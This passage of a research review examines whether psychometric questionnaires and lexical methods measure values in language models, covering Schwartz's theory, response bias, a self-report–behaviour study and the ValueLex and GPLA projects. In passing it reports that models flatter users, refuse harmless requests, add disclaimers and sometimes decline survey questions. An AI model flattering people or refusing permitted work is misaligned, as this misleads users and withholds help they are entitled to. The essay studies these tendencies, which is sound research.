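The researchers then mapped the correlations, as Schwartz had, and measured how far each value lay from its position on a map drawn from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the results for four of the models at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness:

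| Model | Basic prompt | Names | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With the basic prompt, the models did not reproduce the human circle. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for those close to it 18th, where people rank it first. The low rank for caring may reflect the item more than the value, because a chatbot answering as itself has no family or friends to look after.

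The circle is missing because correlations depend on differences between respondents, and 300 runs of one model with one prompt differ very little. Value anchors add those differences. When the prompt named a value, most models also gave high scores to its neighbours on the circle and lower scores to values further around it. Rozen and colleagues interpret this as an implicit understanding of how human values fit together. The result is evidence of the models' knowledge of human values, but it doesn't show that a model has such values when nobody assigns it one. The anchors also came from another questionnaire for the same nineteen values, so the prompts included the theory's own categories. Those categories can't fully explain the result, however, because at a higher temperature Gemma 2 9B came almost as close to the human map with names alone (0.12) as with anchors (0.11).

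### Agreeing with an item and its reverse

Personality inventories include reversed items, which allow a check that Schwartz's portraits do not. People who agree with an item tend to disagree with its reverse, so average answers to the two kinds of item should correlate negatively across many people.

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality inventory. Models that agreed more strongly with an item also tended to agree more strongly with its opposite. In its review of earlier work, *GYROval* gives the correlations as +0.61 to +0.81 for models and −0.69 to −0.82 for people. It mentions them alongside a set of 29 instruments, but they come from only five of these, the inventory's trait scales.

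The sign of the correlation shows whether trait or bias is responsible for most of the differences between respondents. On a five-point scale, a respondent with trait θ and bias b will average θ + b on the forward items and 6 − θ + b on the reversed ones. If trait and bias are independent, then

covariance of the two averages = variance of b − variance of θ

A positive correlation means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. If the correlation is r, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the combined variance in trait and bias. The models' correlation on extraversion was +0.81, so bias accounts for about 90 per cent of that variance.

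Without the five models that gave every item the same number, the correlations range from +0.55 to +0.74. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones did hardly any better. Across the instruments that Meyer and colleagues compared, the ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average person. A tendency to agree doesn't explain the pattern, because some models leaned toward the low end of the scale.

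Researchers cannot run this check on Schwartz's portraits because each one describes something that matters to a person, so none are reversed. This is a concern because, across the 29 instruments, the models' answers to different items agreed less closely when a larger share of the items was reversed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). A high alpha on a value questionnaire with no reversed items is therefore roughly what a biased model would produce, though Meyer and colleagues did not test such a questionnaire.

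### Which answers are stable enough to interpret

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether a model's answers to a survey question are steady enough to tell it apart from other models. They gave twelve models the ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map, named after two political scientists, has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. The researchers asked each question in 30 versions (ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones) and also repeated one version ten times. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

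ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

If a model's answers vary by 0.4 points across repeats and 0.8 across wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences the question is meant to measure.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, and the worst was 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable was among those that worked better, with a median ratio of 0.57, but Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer it and the one on abortion. AceGPT, a model for Arabic, refused the question on national pride. Neither model could be placed on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions.

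Much of the problem came from wording. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by just 0.1. *GYROval* reports that restoring the survey's original wording lowered the ratio for the least stable question from 1.45 to 0.95, so the question passed instead of failing.

The ratio tests whether a question can separate models, which isn't quite the same as whether a model answers it reliably. If all twelve models firmly agreed on an answer, they would differ so little that even slight noise would make the question fail. Most of the twelve were small open models, so newer and larger ones may do better.

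### Self-report and behaviour across 25 models

A model could give consistent answers about itself that are wrong. Song and colleagues found that models' value rankings on questionnaires agreed poorly with their preferences among pre-written replies. A critic could attribute this mismatch to the human categories, since models may have stable tendencies that no theory of human values or personality describes.

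*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this by replacing the categories and keeping the questionnaire format. It began with twelve kinds of behaviour on which language models are known to differ, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. For each kind, Contreras wrote five multiple-choice scenarios and 20 statements to rate on a five-point scale, about half of them reverse-scored. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered all 300 items 30 times.

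Factor analysis of the 240 rated statements gave five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the factors were nearly the same in both halves of the data. These figures are slightly inflated because Contreras kept the 100 statements that grouped most cleanly and set each one's direction by its loading.

The study measured behaviour by giving each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and model raters agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

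Guardedness is the clearest case. People agreed on it more than on any other factor, yet their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but a model's description of its own verbosity hardly predicted how many words it wrote (0.12).

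Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain the low correlations. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of up to 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. With only 25 models, the result for any single factor is uncertain, but the average is clearly low. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used a model to judge behaviour would therefore have found the questionnaire fairly valid.

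### Categories or format

Contreras's result suggests that better categories alone won't fix self-report. The traits tested were not values, so models may report their values more accurately than their caution, but the evidence on values suggests the same problem. *GYROval* describes STONIC, a benchmark that kept Schwartz's categories but changed the format. It compared models' answers to his 40 portraits with their free-text responses to situations. Within the same model, the two rankings of values had a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 comparisons. Contreras found a similar mismatch within self-report, where rated statements and scenarios about the same behaviours ranked the models in unrelated orders (−0.07).

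A lexicon-based questionnaire would share most of these problems if models had to rate words on a scale. Schwartz's original survey was a list of nouns and adjectives to rate, so a lexicon-based one would give respondents nearly the same task with a different selection of words. Reversing the items would be awkward in both surveys because most value words express praise. The opposite of "honest" or "dutiful" names a fault, which a model may reject for reasons that have little to do with how much it values the virtue.

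Each of the 224 items in *GYROval* describes a situation and offers two defensible courses of action, one for each end of an Inglehart–Welzel axis. The items combine seven themes, such as family and work, with four roles for the model, such as adviser or judge, and eight aspects of the two axes. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall at one end. The rank order of the twenty models tested was more stable than chance would produce across themes, roles, sampling temperatures and two languages, although scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale.

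Making a model choose between two options avoids bias toward high or low numbers, but it can introduce bias toward the first or second option. An automatic check could identify the option that counts toward the score in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. The main test never swapped the order. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher on every theme and in every role, which would also make the rankings look stable. A pilot with swapped options found no substantial effect, but its size and details are missing from the records. The benchmark also has no human results, so there is no way to tell whether its items work for people.

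Some failures come from the theory behind the items, and changing the response format would not fix them. Even in people, who can use a rating scale, a single score for fairness hid two different concerns, and the moral foundations items had different factor loadings in different cultures.

### The case for starting from a theory

Answers to items written from a theory can be checked against the pattern the theory predicts. If a model gave high marks to everything, subtracting its average would remove that bias, and the remaining differences would not be expected to form Schwartz's circle. Checking for the circle can therefore expose meaningless answers even when alpha is high. It is less useful for confirming that answers are meaningful, because a model can produce the circle from knowledge of how people's values are related.

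Established questionnaires also come with human data. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 21 of them Schwartz portraits, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models answered more like richer and better-educated people and more like people in more Western countries. Showing this with a newly written test would have required a survey on the same scale. Earlier research had found metric invariance for the short portrait questionnaire in this survey, which supports comparing correlations across countries, though not averages.

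The agreement scores need careful interpretation. For each answer, Wightman and colleagues divided the distance between the model's response and the person's by the number of points on the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. A model that answered 3 to every six-point question could never score below 0.5, and the overall scores ranged from about 0.58 to 0.75. Differences in scores between groups of people are more informative than the scores themselves. Some models also often declined to answer, and refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 21 per cent.

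Finally, researchers can compare results across studies that use the same theory. There is no agreed way to convert between Schwartz's values, the Inglehart–Welzel axes and Geert Hofstede's older cultural dimensions, as *GYROval* points out. Using Schwartz's scheme, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in one ten-dimensional space. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Most were further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a value system of their own, more uniform than any human population's. But about 92 per cent of the distance came from a shift in average scores, and a consistent response bias can also shift averages. The common scale shows that the models' answers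 are unusual, but deciding whether their values are unusual would require a check for bias like the one Meyer and colleagues ran on personality.

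## Collecting values from a dictionary

Boele De Raad and a few other European psychologists disputed Schwartz's conclusion that his theory probably omits no major motive, because a theory's categories depend on what the theorist happens to think of. They collected value words from a dictionary instead, reasoning that if speakers have a word for everything that matters to them, a full list of those words should cover all their values.

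### The lexical hypothesis

This assumption, the lexical hypothesis, comes from research on personality. In 1884 the British scientist Francis Galton sampled the index of Roget's Thesaurus for words about character and estimated that English had at least a thousand. In 1936 the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged dictionary and found about 18,000 words for ways people differ, of which some 4,500 named stable traits. Their successors shortened such lists, had people rate themselves and others on the words, and looked for words whose ratings were correlated. Keny and Banerjee (2025), in *Historical Development of the Psycho-lexical Approach in Understanding Personality*, count the Big Five personality traits among the results.

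Lewis Goldberg gave the lexical hypothesis its usual form in 1981: people need to talk about the differences between individuals that matter most in daily life, so they coin words for them. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, write that more significant characteristics are more likely to be expressed in language. Some lexical researchers go further and take a trait's importance to be proportional to the number of words for it. This is a much stronger claim than that important things have words, and the method's statistics implicitly depend on it.

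Goldberg's reasoning also fits traits better than values. English speakers need the word "lazy" because some people are lazy and others aren't. They have less reason to coin a word for a value that nearly everyone holds strongly, because the word wouldn't help them tell people apart. Component analysis can also miss such values. If every respondent rates a word 5 out of 5, the ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and the word can't belong to any component.

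### From a word list to components

Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik were the first to apply the method to values. In 2002 they collected 560 value words in Estonian, cut the list to 78 and asked 294 people how far each one named a guiding principle in their lives. Principal component analysis gave six components: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. Scores on Schwartz's survey barely predicted some of these components, and Aavik and Allik concluded that Estonian values had a cultural part that the survey missed.

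Similar studies followed in other languages:

| Language | Words rated | Raters | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78 | 294 | 6 |
| German (Austria) | 383 nouns, 299 adjectives | 456 | 5 for nouns, 4 for adjectives |
| Dutch | 641 | 634 | 8 |
| Spanish | 566 | 532 | 7 |

Benevolence, or something close to it, appeared in most of these studies. Broadmindedness was a separate component only in Estonian, and idealism only in Spanish.

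The Spanish study shows how many decisions stand between a dictionary and a set of values. The researchers started from a database of 31,428 common words and reduced it in five steps:

1. One researcher removed words unrelated to human behaviour or thought, such as names of objects, which left 9,762.
2. The same researcher removed words that clearly did not describe values, such as those with negative connotations, which left 2,356.
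3. Three judges removed the words that all of them agreed were not values, which left 952.
4. Eight judges, all academics or doctoral students, rated how well each remaining word described a value. Dropping the low scorers left 650.
5. Two judges removed synonyms, which left 566.

One person therefore made more than 90 per cent of the cuts. Most were surely uncontroversial, but excluding negative words is a substantive choice, because someone whose strongest conviction is a hatred of cruelty or humiliation has to find a positive word that comes close. The database itself contained only words of three to twelve letters, on the grounds that longer words are mostly scholarly. That rule excludes *responsabilidad* (responsibility) and *independencia* (independence), but not the adjective *responsable*.

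Undergraduates with an average age of 22 rated each of the 566 words from 1 to 5 according to how much it guided them. About 80 per cent of the students were women, and more than 80 per cent were studying psychology or teaching.

Applied to the correlations among the students' ratings, the usual criteria allowed anything from five to ten components. The researchers chose seven because they could not interpret some of the components in larger solutions, and because seven gave more values than five with about the same stability. The seven were social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, equilibrium, family and idealism. Together they accounted for 34.5 per cent of the variation between students' ratings, leaving about two-thirds unexplained.

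Before rotation, the first component captured 17 per cent of the variance, which the researchers took as a sign of a general value factor. It could also reflect a tendency to rate everything high or low, the kind of bias that Meyer and colleagues found in language models. A list of positive words with no reversed items can't separate the two explanations.

Respect for parents is covered no better here than in Schwartz's questionnaire. The words the Spanish researchers list as typical of "family" include married life, parenthood, home and a stable job. These relate to having a family of one's own, and none concerns what people owe their parents.

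### Three languages and 139 shared words

Each of these studies describes one language. To compare languages, researchers have to find words that the lists share. *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (De Raad et al., 2016) compared lists of 641 Dutch, 496 Austrian and 566 Spanish terms. Only 139 terms were common to all three, between 22 and 28 per cent of each list.

With these 139 terms they found five components:

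- self-direction, which includes autonomy, dialogue and individualism;
- virtue, which includes sincerity, care and respect;
- pleasure, which includes enjoyment, vitality and cheerfulness;
- spirituality, which includes religion, chastity and tradition;
- pride and reputation, which includes wealth and achievement.

The pruning had also removed the names of ideologies and religious confessions, because a word like "Catholicism" names a whole body of beliefs and not a single goal. But a devout Catholic or a committed socialist might answer "Catholicism" or "socialism" when asked what guides them, and would have to express it through "religion" or "equality" instead. Pruners did not always exclude the same words, and the Spanish list kept "nationalism".

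Matching words across languages raises the same problem as matching "immoral" with *bu daode*. When the Spanish researchers compared their components with earlier ones, a single translator translated the Dutch, Estonian and Austrian terms into Spanish from English versions, so the terms had been translated twice.

De Raad and colleagues also ran a larger analysis that kept more of the words and looked for components shared by the three groups. This again gave five components, but different ones. One combined care and support with trust, communication and shared pleasure, and others concerned competence and status. None captured as much as 30 per cent of the variance in the "pleasure" or "virtue" components found with the 139 terms. The choice of words changed the values that emerged, even though the respondents were from the same three countries.

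### A Chinese list with political vocabulary

According to Chen and Ye, lexicons of values exist mainly for English and other European languages. In *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values*, Pan and Huang (2023) set out to build one for China, using three sources rather than a dictionary. In an online survey, 952 people said what was most important to them personally, which produced 56 words. The four volumes of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China* also produced 56, many of them the same. Earlier Chinese and foreign questionnaires and research supplied 555 more. Students then merged and discarded words, and additional volunteers helped remove those that few people considered important, leaving a final list of 76.

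Pan and Huang showed this list to 1,814 people and asked each to pick the five values that mattered most. Health came first with 630 picks, followed by patriotism (406), honesty (371), family affection (349) and freedom (290). The researchers then grouped the 33 most popular words by how often people picked them together, leaving out the other 43. This gave four categories: self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, interpersonal ethics and social development.

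The two surveys show how much a list of words can change what people report:

| Value | Named unprompted (952 people) | Picked from the list (1,814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Family affection | 35% | 19% |
| Health | 28% | 35% |
| Friendship | 10% | 4% |
| Patriotism | 4% | 22% |

People gave fewer than two words on average in the open survey and five from the list, so the percentage for each value should have risen, but those for friendship and family affection fell. Pan and Huang attribute the rise of patriotism partly to a strong sense of social responsibility, and they argue that many Chinese people have internalised the "core socialist values" that the government has promoted since 2012. But people may recognise "patriotism" on a list as a good answer without having it in mind when they describe what matters to them. Pan and Huang acknowledge that people may accept some of these values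 without making them part of how they see themselves.

Taking words from a political leader's books also had a drawback, because it added words that are prominent in official language but that almost no one picked. "Co-building" received 9 picks, "co-discussing" 6 and "mutual learning" 3. A word's presence in a society's texts is therefore weak evidence that individuals care about what it names.

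Perhaps the oddest omission is *xiao*, or filial piety. It is an obvious candidate for a Chinese list, yet it is missing from both 56-word lists and from the final 76. Pan and Huang combined words with similar meanings and kept the most frequent one, so they may have merged *xiao* into "family affection". If so, the list no longer separates duty to one's parents from affection for relatives in general, or reciprocal piety from authoritarian piety.

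The list does contain *wenming*, whose negation Chinese speakers use to describe spitting and littering. It may therefore capture a concern with public manners that the moral foundations lack. However, *wenming* appears as "civilization" in the English version, and the 123 people who chose it may have meant good manners, national progress or both.

### The exchange with Schwartz

De Raad and colleagues presented their approach as a way to fix weaknesses in Schwartz's. They argued that his scheme gives too much room to security and too little to aesthetics, that it omits many of the value words people use, and that its fixed framework can't pick up what is specific to a culture. Schwartz rejected most of these criticisms in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017).

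He in turn found it strange that De Raad's components had no place for security, since concern for safety overrides other motives when people feel threatened and right-wing politicians appeal to it constantly. The only word that referred to it directly was the 43rd item under competence and self-realisation. The Chinese list partly supports him. In the open survey, 19 people named "safety", as many as named "diligent", but the word is missing from the final 76, so the method can evidently lose a value that people name without prompting.

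Schwartz's answer on aesthetics, that few people are strongly motivated by beauty, is less convincing. His evidence is that when he asked researchers in 20 countries to add missing values to his survey, none proposed anything aesthetic, and that in De Raad's data the word "aesthetics" had no component of its own but grouped with comfort, consumption and sexuality. But the lexical approach was meant to replace asking researchers. The word is also ambiguous. Among the Spanish students it grouped with elegance, good looks and popularity, while the "world of beauty" in Schwartz's survey means the beauty of nature and the arts. Both tests could fail to detect a person's devotion to music.

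Schwartz accepted that his questionnaires omit many words but denied that this counts against his theory, because he never meant to catalogue value terms. According to the theory, any value, whatever a culture calls it, will fall somewhere on the circle depending on which motives it shares with other values and which it opposes.

This defence makes the theory harder to refute, because if every new word belongs somewhere on the circle, no word can show that the theory is incomplete. The order of the values can still be tested, but the evidence on it is mixed. On a map of the Spanish ratings, power and stimulation lay almost together, as did universalism and security, although Schwartz's circle separates both pairs. The map also had two areas that his ten values hardly covered. However, Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) examined the circle with data from both traditions in *Personal values and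 their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, and Schwartz reports that they found it even with an Estonian inventory built from the lexicon. He suggests that other lexical maps may differ because of their methods and choice of words, or because values really form a sphere that looks different from different angles. The sphere may be right, but many orders that contradict the circle could then be explained as views from another angle.

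He also pointed out that De Raad's group ended up doing what they had criticised. To compare three countries, they had to drop most of each country's own vocabulary and apply common categories to everyone. Even the larger analysis lost much of what was specific to each language. For five of the 15 values found in the separate languages, no shared component captured even half of the variance. His criticism seems correct, and the loss would grow with every language added.

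Another of Schwartz's checks is weaker than it looks. He compared how the Netherlands, Austria and Spain ranked on De Raad's five components with how they ranked on older cultural dimensions. The countries ranked in the same order on pleasure as on "affective autonomy", his own measure of how far a culture encourages people to seek enjoyment. Virtue also had a perfect match. Schwartz took these matches as support for those two components but not for the others. However, three countries can be ranked in only six orders, so each comparison has a one-in-six chance of matching perfectly. He made eight comparisons, so we would expect one or two matches by chance alone.

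De Raad and colleagues defended the lexical approach in a reply in the same journal that year. The earlier Spanish study contains some of the most useful evidence for their side. Its seven components together predicted each of Schwartz's ten values well, whereas his values predicted "equilibrium", which covers harmony and good sense, only moderately. This suggests that the Spanish list covered nearly everything in Schwartz's list and something more. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers scored Schwartz's values from 88 words in the Spanish list, so the two sets of scores partly share their data. Equilibrium was also one of the less stable components when they split the words into halves and analysed each half separately.

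Schwartz ended with a challenge to show that lexical components improve the prediction of attitudes and behaviour while keeping their broad coverage. The Spanish study did not attempt this. It related values to personality traits, and most of those links were moderate. Schwartz has some behavioural evidence from a cooperation game, in which benevolence and power predicted who shared money. The lexical studies have the stronger case on coverage, but covering more words is less useful if nobody knows which of the extra words help predict attitudes or behaviour.

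### Values that have no word of their own

Both sides largely accept the lexical hypothesis, treating the vocabulary as a reasonable record of what people value. The hypothesis can fail in several ways.

A language may have no word for a value its speakers hold, just as Mongolian long had no general term for morality. A single word can also cover two values, as "fairness" covers both equality and proportionality (rewarding people in line with their effort). A dictionary study could hardly have discovered this distinction, because all its respondents rate the one word "fairness" and their ratings don't show which value they mean. Everyday English has the word "equality" for the first value but no comparably common noun for the second.

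Speakers may also express what they value in verbs or whole phrases. The clearest evidence comes from personality research. In *Personality in Swahili culture*, Garrashi, De Raad and Barelds (2024) looked for trait words in a language with very few adjectives. They collected 3,732 terms from a Swahili dictionary and native speakers' free descriptions, and kept the 948 most relevant. Of these, 531 were nouns, 391 were verbs and only 26 were adjectives, so a study restricted to adjectives, as is traditional in English, would have discarded 97 per cent of them.

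The researchers turned 661 of the terms into short sentences and had 480 students use these to rate themselves and others. They found six factors, which they named virtue, imprudence, negative valence, self-importance, deceptiveness and attentive conversation. These look quite unlike the Big Five. It is especially hard to imagine attentive conversation emerging as a main personality dimension from a list of English adjectives. The difference could come from the culture, the kinds of words or the sentences, and the team analysed nouns and verbs separately to see what each contributed.

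*Personality in Swahili culture* is about traits, and nobody has shown that the same holds for values. But value researchers face the same choice of word class. A study in Northern Sotho, a South African language, used 138 nouns because the language lacks adjectives. The Spanish judges preferred nouns unless another form sounded more natural, and their final list still needed phrases such as "being admired". Longer expressions are a greater difficulty. No dictionary has an entry for "not being a burden on my children", though many old people would put that goal near the top of their list.

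Collecting free descriptions, as the Swahili team did, would catch some of these. The method would then rely less on the dictionary and more on asking people directly, as Pan and Huang did in their open survey.

Many of the words that a dictionary does supply are also ambiguous, because they name traits as well as values. The philosopher William Alston observed that it is contradictory to call someone cooperative if they rarely comply with reasonable requests, but that someone can have a strong need for close relationships and do little about it. The Chinese list includes "intelligent", "brave" and "cautious". A person who picks "brave" may admire courage because they lack it, or may be describing themselves. Researchers tell respondents to rate what guides them, but the word alone doesn't distinguish the value from the trait.

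### Twelve words for courtesy

A language can also have many words for one value, and this affects the results even if every word is a good one. Suppose a list contains a group of k words whose ratings all correlate at r with one another and at zero with everything else. If each word's ratings have a variance of 1, adding up the k ratings and dividing by the square root of k gives the component for that group. Its size, meaning the variance it captures, is

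size = 1 + (k − 1) × r

If r is 0.4, twelve words for courtesy, such as "politeness", "manners" and "civility", give a component of size 1 + 11 × 0.4 = 5.4, and two words for fairness give one of size 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. In a list of only these fourteen words, courtesy would account for 39 per cent of the variation and fairness for 10 per cent.

Courtesy has the larger component because twelve of the fourteen words are about it. How much people care about either value doesn't affect the calculation, because correlations don't depend on average ratings. The result would be the same if respondents rated every word 4.5 out of 5 on average.

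The effect matters most when researchers decide which components to keep. In the Spanish study, the seventh component, the last one kept, had a size of 8.2 before rotation. By the formula, a separate group of words correlating at 0.4 would need 19 members to match it. Even eight perfect synonyms would fall short, because a separate group's component can't be larger than the number of words in the group. Real words also correlate with words outside their group, so the threshold isn't this sharp. But a value with two or three words will usually be absorbed into a larger component or end up in one that researchers discard. This may have happened to security in De Raad's data, where its one direct word came far down the list for competence.

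People may sometimes have more words for things that matter to them, so the twelve words for courtesy could be evidence that English speakers care about it. But vocabularies also grow for other reasons. English has both "freedom" and "liberty" because it kept a Germanic word and borrowed a French one, while German has only *Freiheit*. The extra word is weak evidence that English speakers value freedom more than German speakers do.

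Removing synonyms reduces the problem but makes the result depend more on the judgment of the people who remove them. If judges cut the courtesy words from twelve to four, the component shrinks from 5.4 to 2.2. The two Spanish judges removed 84 words at this stage, and another pair might have removed different ones. The same arithmetic applies when the words come from a language model, as in the ValueLex and GPLA projects, since a model can produce any number of near-synonyms.

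Asking people to pick their top values, as Pan and Huang did, reverses the effect because synonyms split the vote. "Win-win", "mutual help", "cooperation" and "mutual benefit" received 62, 61, 59 and 38 picks, so each looks unimportant. If no one picked more than one of them, 220 people chose some form of working together. A single word with that many picks would have ranked 11th of the 76, just ahead of money.

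## Building value categories from the words of language models

A theorist seems more likely to overlook a value in language models than in people, since Schwartz derived his ten values from human needs. Two teams have therefore tried to do for models what De Raad and others did for speakers of Dutch and Spanish. They collected value words from text that models wrote and looked for words that go together. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) called their method ValueLex in *Beyond Human Norms*. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced GPLA in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* and reported that its categories describe models better than Schwartz's do.

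### Asking models for a list

Biedma and colleagues assume that the lexical hypothesis holds for models, so that a model's important values will appear as single words. This assumption is harder to defend for models than for people. Goldberg argued that speakers coin words for the differences they need to talk about, but models learned words like "honesty" from text that people wrote. A model's list can therefore show only which human words it uses to describe itself.

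The team gave 32 models 15 prompts, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system." They ran the models under different settings for randomness and counted each configuration as a separate respondent, which made 525. The answers contained 43,884 words, which came down to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis grouped terms that tended to appear in the same answers, a clustering program refined the groups by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 named them:

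| Dimension | Subdimensions | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent, user-oriented | accuracy, knowledge, helpful, informative |
| Character | Social, idealistic | empathy, friendliness, altruism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional, ethical | confidentiality, explainability, justice, unbiased |

The prompts may explain much of the Competence dimension. Eight of the 15 tell the model to answer as a language model, and several others ask what guides its responses. A pharmacist asked to list their values "as a pharmacist" would probably also put accuracy near the top and leave out family.

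Biedma and colleagues ran the same procedure on base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They got 564 distinct terms from 183 respondents and 11,652 words, or one for every 21 words, compared with one for every 223 in the main list. The base models' terms included religion, family, marriage, loyalty and money, none of which is among the 24 terms the paper prints for the assistants. The groups formed from the base models' terms resembled Schwartz's broad categories.

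Biedma and colleagues conclude that training shifts a model's values, but a base model has no settled point of view to shift. When they had one complete a sentence beginning with "I", it wrote a question about upgrading computer memory. Its list of values is likewise a guess at what somebody might have written. Comparing base models with assistants does show that a word list from assistants can lack loyalty and religion from the start, even though the underlying models have learned those words well.

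To measure how strongly each model holds the new values, the team adapted a psychological test in which people finish sentences such as "My greatest worry is…". GPT-4 scored the endings and agreed well with human scorers (a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models scored highest on Competence, especially the larger ones. But the team chose the 50 openings partly to draw out the dimensions it had already found. A model that completes "Being transparent…", for example, will probably write about transparency. The test therefore can't show that these dimensions matter to models when nobody raises them.

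### Objections to ValueLex

Ye, Zhang and colleagues argue that direct questions encourage models, like people, to give the answers they have learned are acceptable. They compared the ValueLex words with Schwartz's ten values using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. No word was close enough to achievement, self-direction or hedonism to count as a match. This check looks too strict, because the ValueLex words include "freedom" and "creativity", which are markers of self-direction in Schwartz's survey.

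Ye, Zhang and colleagues have a stronger case against the way ValueLex relates values to each other. Instead of correlating scores, ValueLex counts how often two words appear in the same answer. Near-synonyms can therefore look unrelated, because a model that has just written "honesty" will probably not add "truthfulness". When Ye, Zhang and colleagues used the ValueLex answers to work out how Schwartz's values relate, the result mostly contradicted the circle in which he arranges them. That circle is an odd standard for a project that doubts whether his values suit models, but the objection about near-synonyms doesn't depend on it.

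They also point out that changing the randomness settings barely changes a model's values, so the 525 respondents are effectively closer to 32. Rozen and colleagues had the same problem earlier with repeated runs of one prompt. Finally, Biedma and colleagues never tested whether their three dimensions were reliable or predicted anything.

### GPLA step by step

GPLA infers values from what models write about other things. It has six steps:

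1. The researchers gathered text that models had written for three earlier projects, including advice to users and answers from a safety dataset. They added the ValueLex words.
2. A language model cut the text into "perceptions", short statements that each express a concern, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects."
3. Kaleido, a model that generates value names, labelled each perception. Together with the ValueLex words, this gave 127,407 labels and 1,183 distinct terms.
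4. A filter compared the terms by shared wording and by embedding. Where two overlapped in meaning, it kept the more frequent one. This left 123 values.
5. A language model wrote one advice question for each value, for instance about choosing between a job one loves and one that pays well. The researchers put all 123 questions to 693 "subjects", which were 33 models under 21 different instructions. They then scored every subject on every value, using all of its answers.
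6. Principal component analysis grouped the values. The sizes of the components levelled off at the fifth or sixth, and the researchers kept five because these were reliable. They dropped values that did not load clearly on any of them.

The published factors contain 92 of the 123 values:

| Factor | Number of values | Highest loadings | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
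| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.72 |

Social responsibility has the highest alpha mainly because it has the most values. With 43 values, an alpha of 0.957 requires an average correlation of only 0.34. The four rationality values have an alpha of 0.722, which requires an average correlation of 0.39, so they correlate slightly more strongly with one another. The filter also left near-synonyms, such as "equity" and "equality" or "timeliness" and "punctuality", which enlarge a factor just as surplus words from a dictionary do.

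The name "social responsibility" is also an interpretation. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores. It spanned empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Human ratings of the items' content linked the component to claiming inner experiences and agreeing with flattering statements. These habits may be weaker in the free text that GPLA scores, but a factor made of 43 mostly agreeable words could still partly measure how agreeable a model sounds. Raters could check this by judging how flattering each word is.

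### Where the words come from

In GPLA, 96 per cent of the labels came from Kaleido, so a model can receive a score for "equity" without having used the word. This differs from a dictionary study, in which people rate words from their own vocabulary.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Kaleido, a model built from 31,000 everyday situations that people had typed into an online demonstration. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, about 218,000 in all, and Kaleido, a smaller model, learned to produce similar lists. GPLA's vocabulary is therefore largely GPT-4's vocabulary for discussing everyday dilemmas in English.

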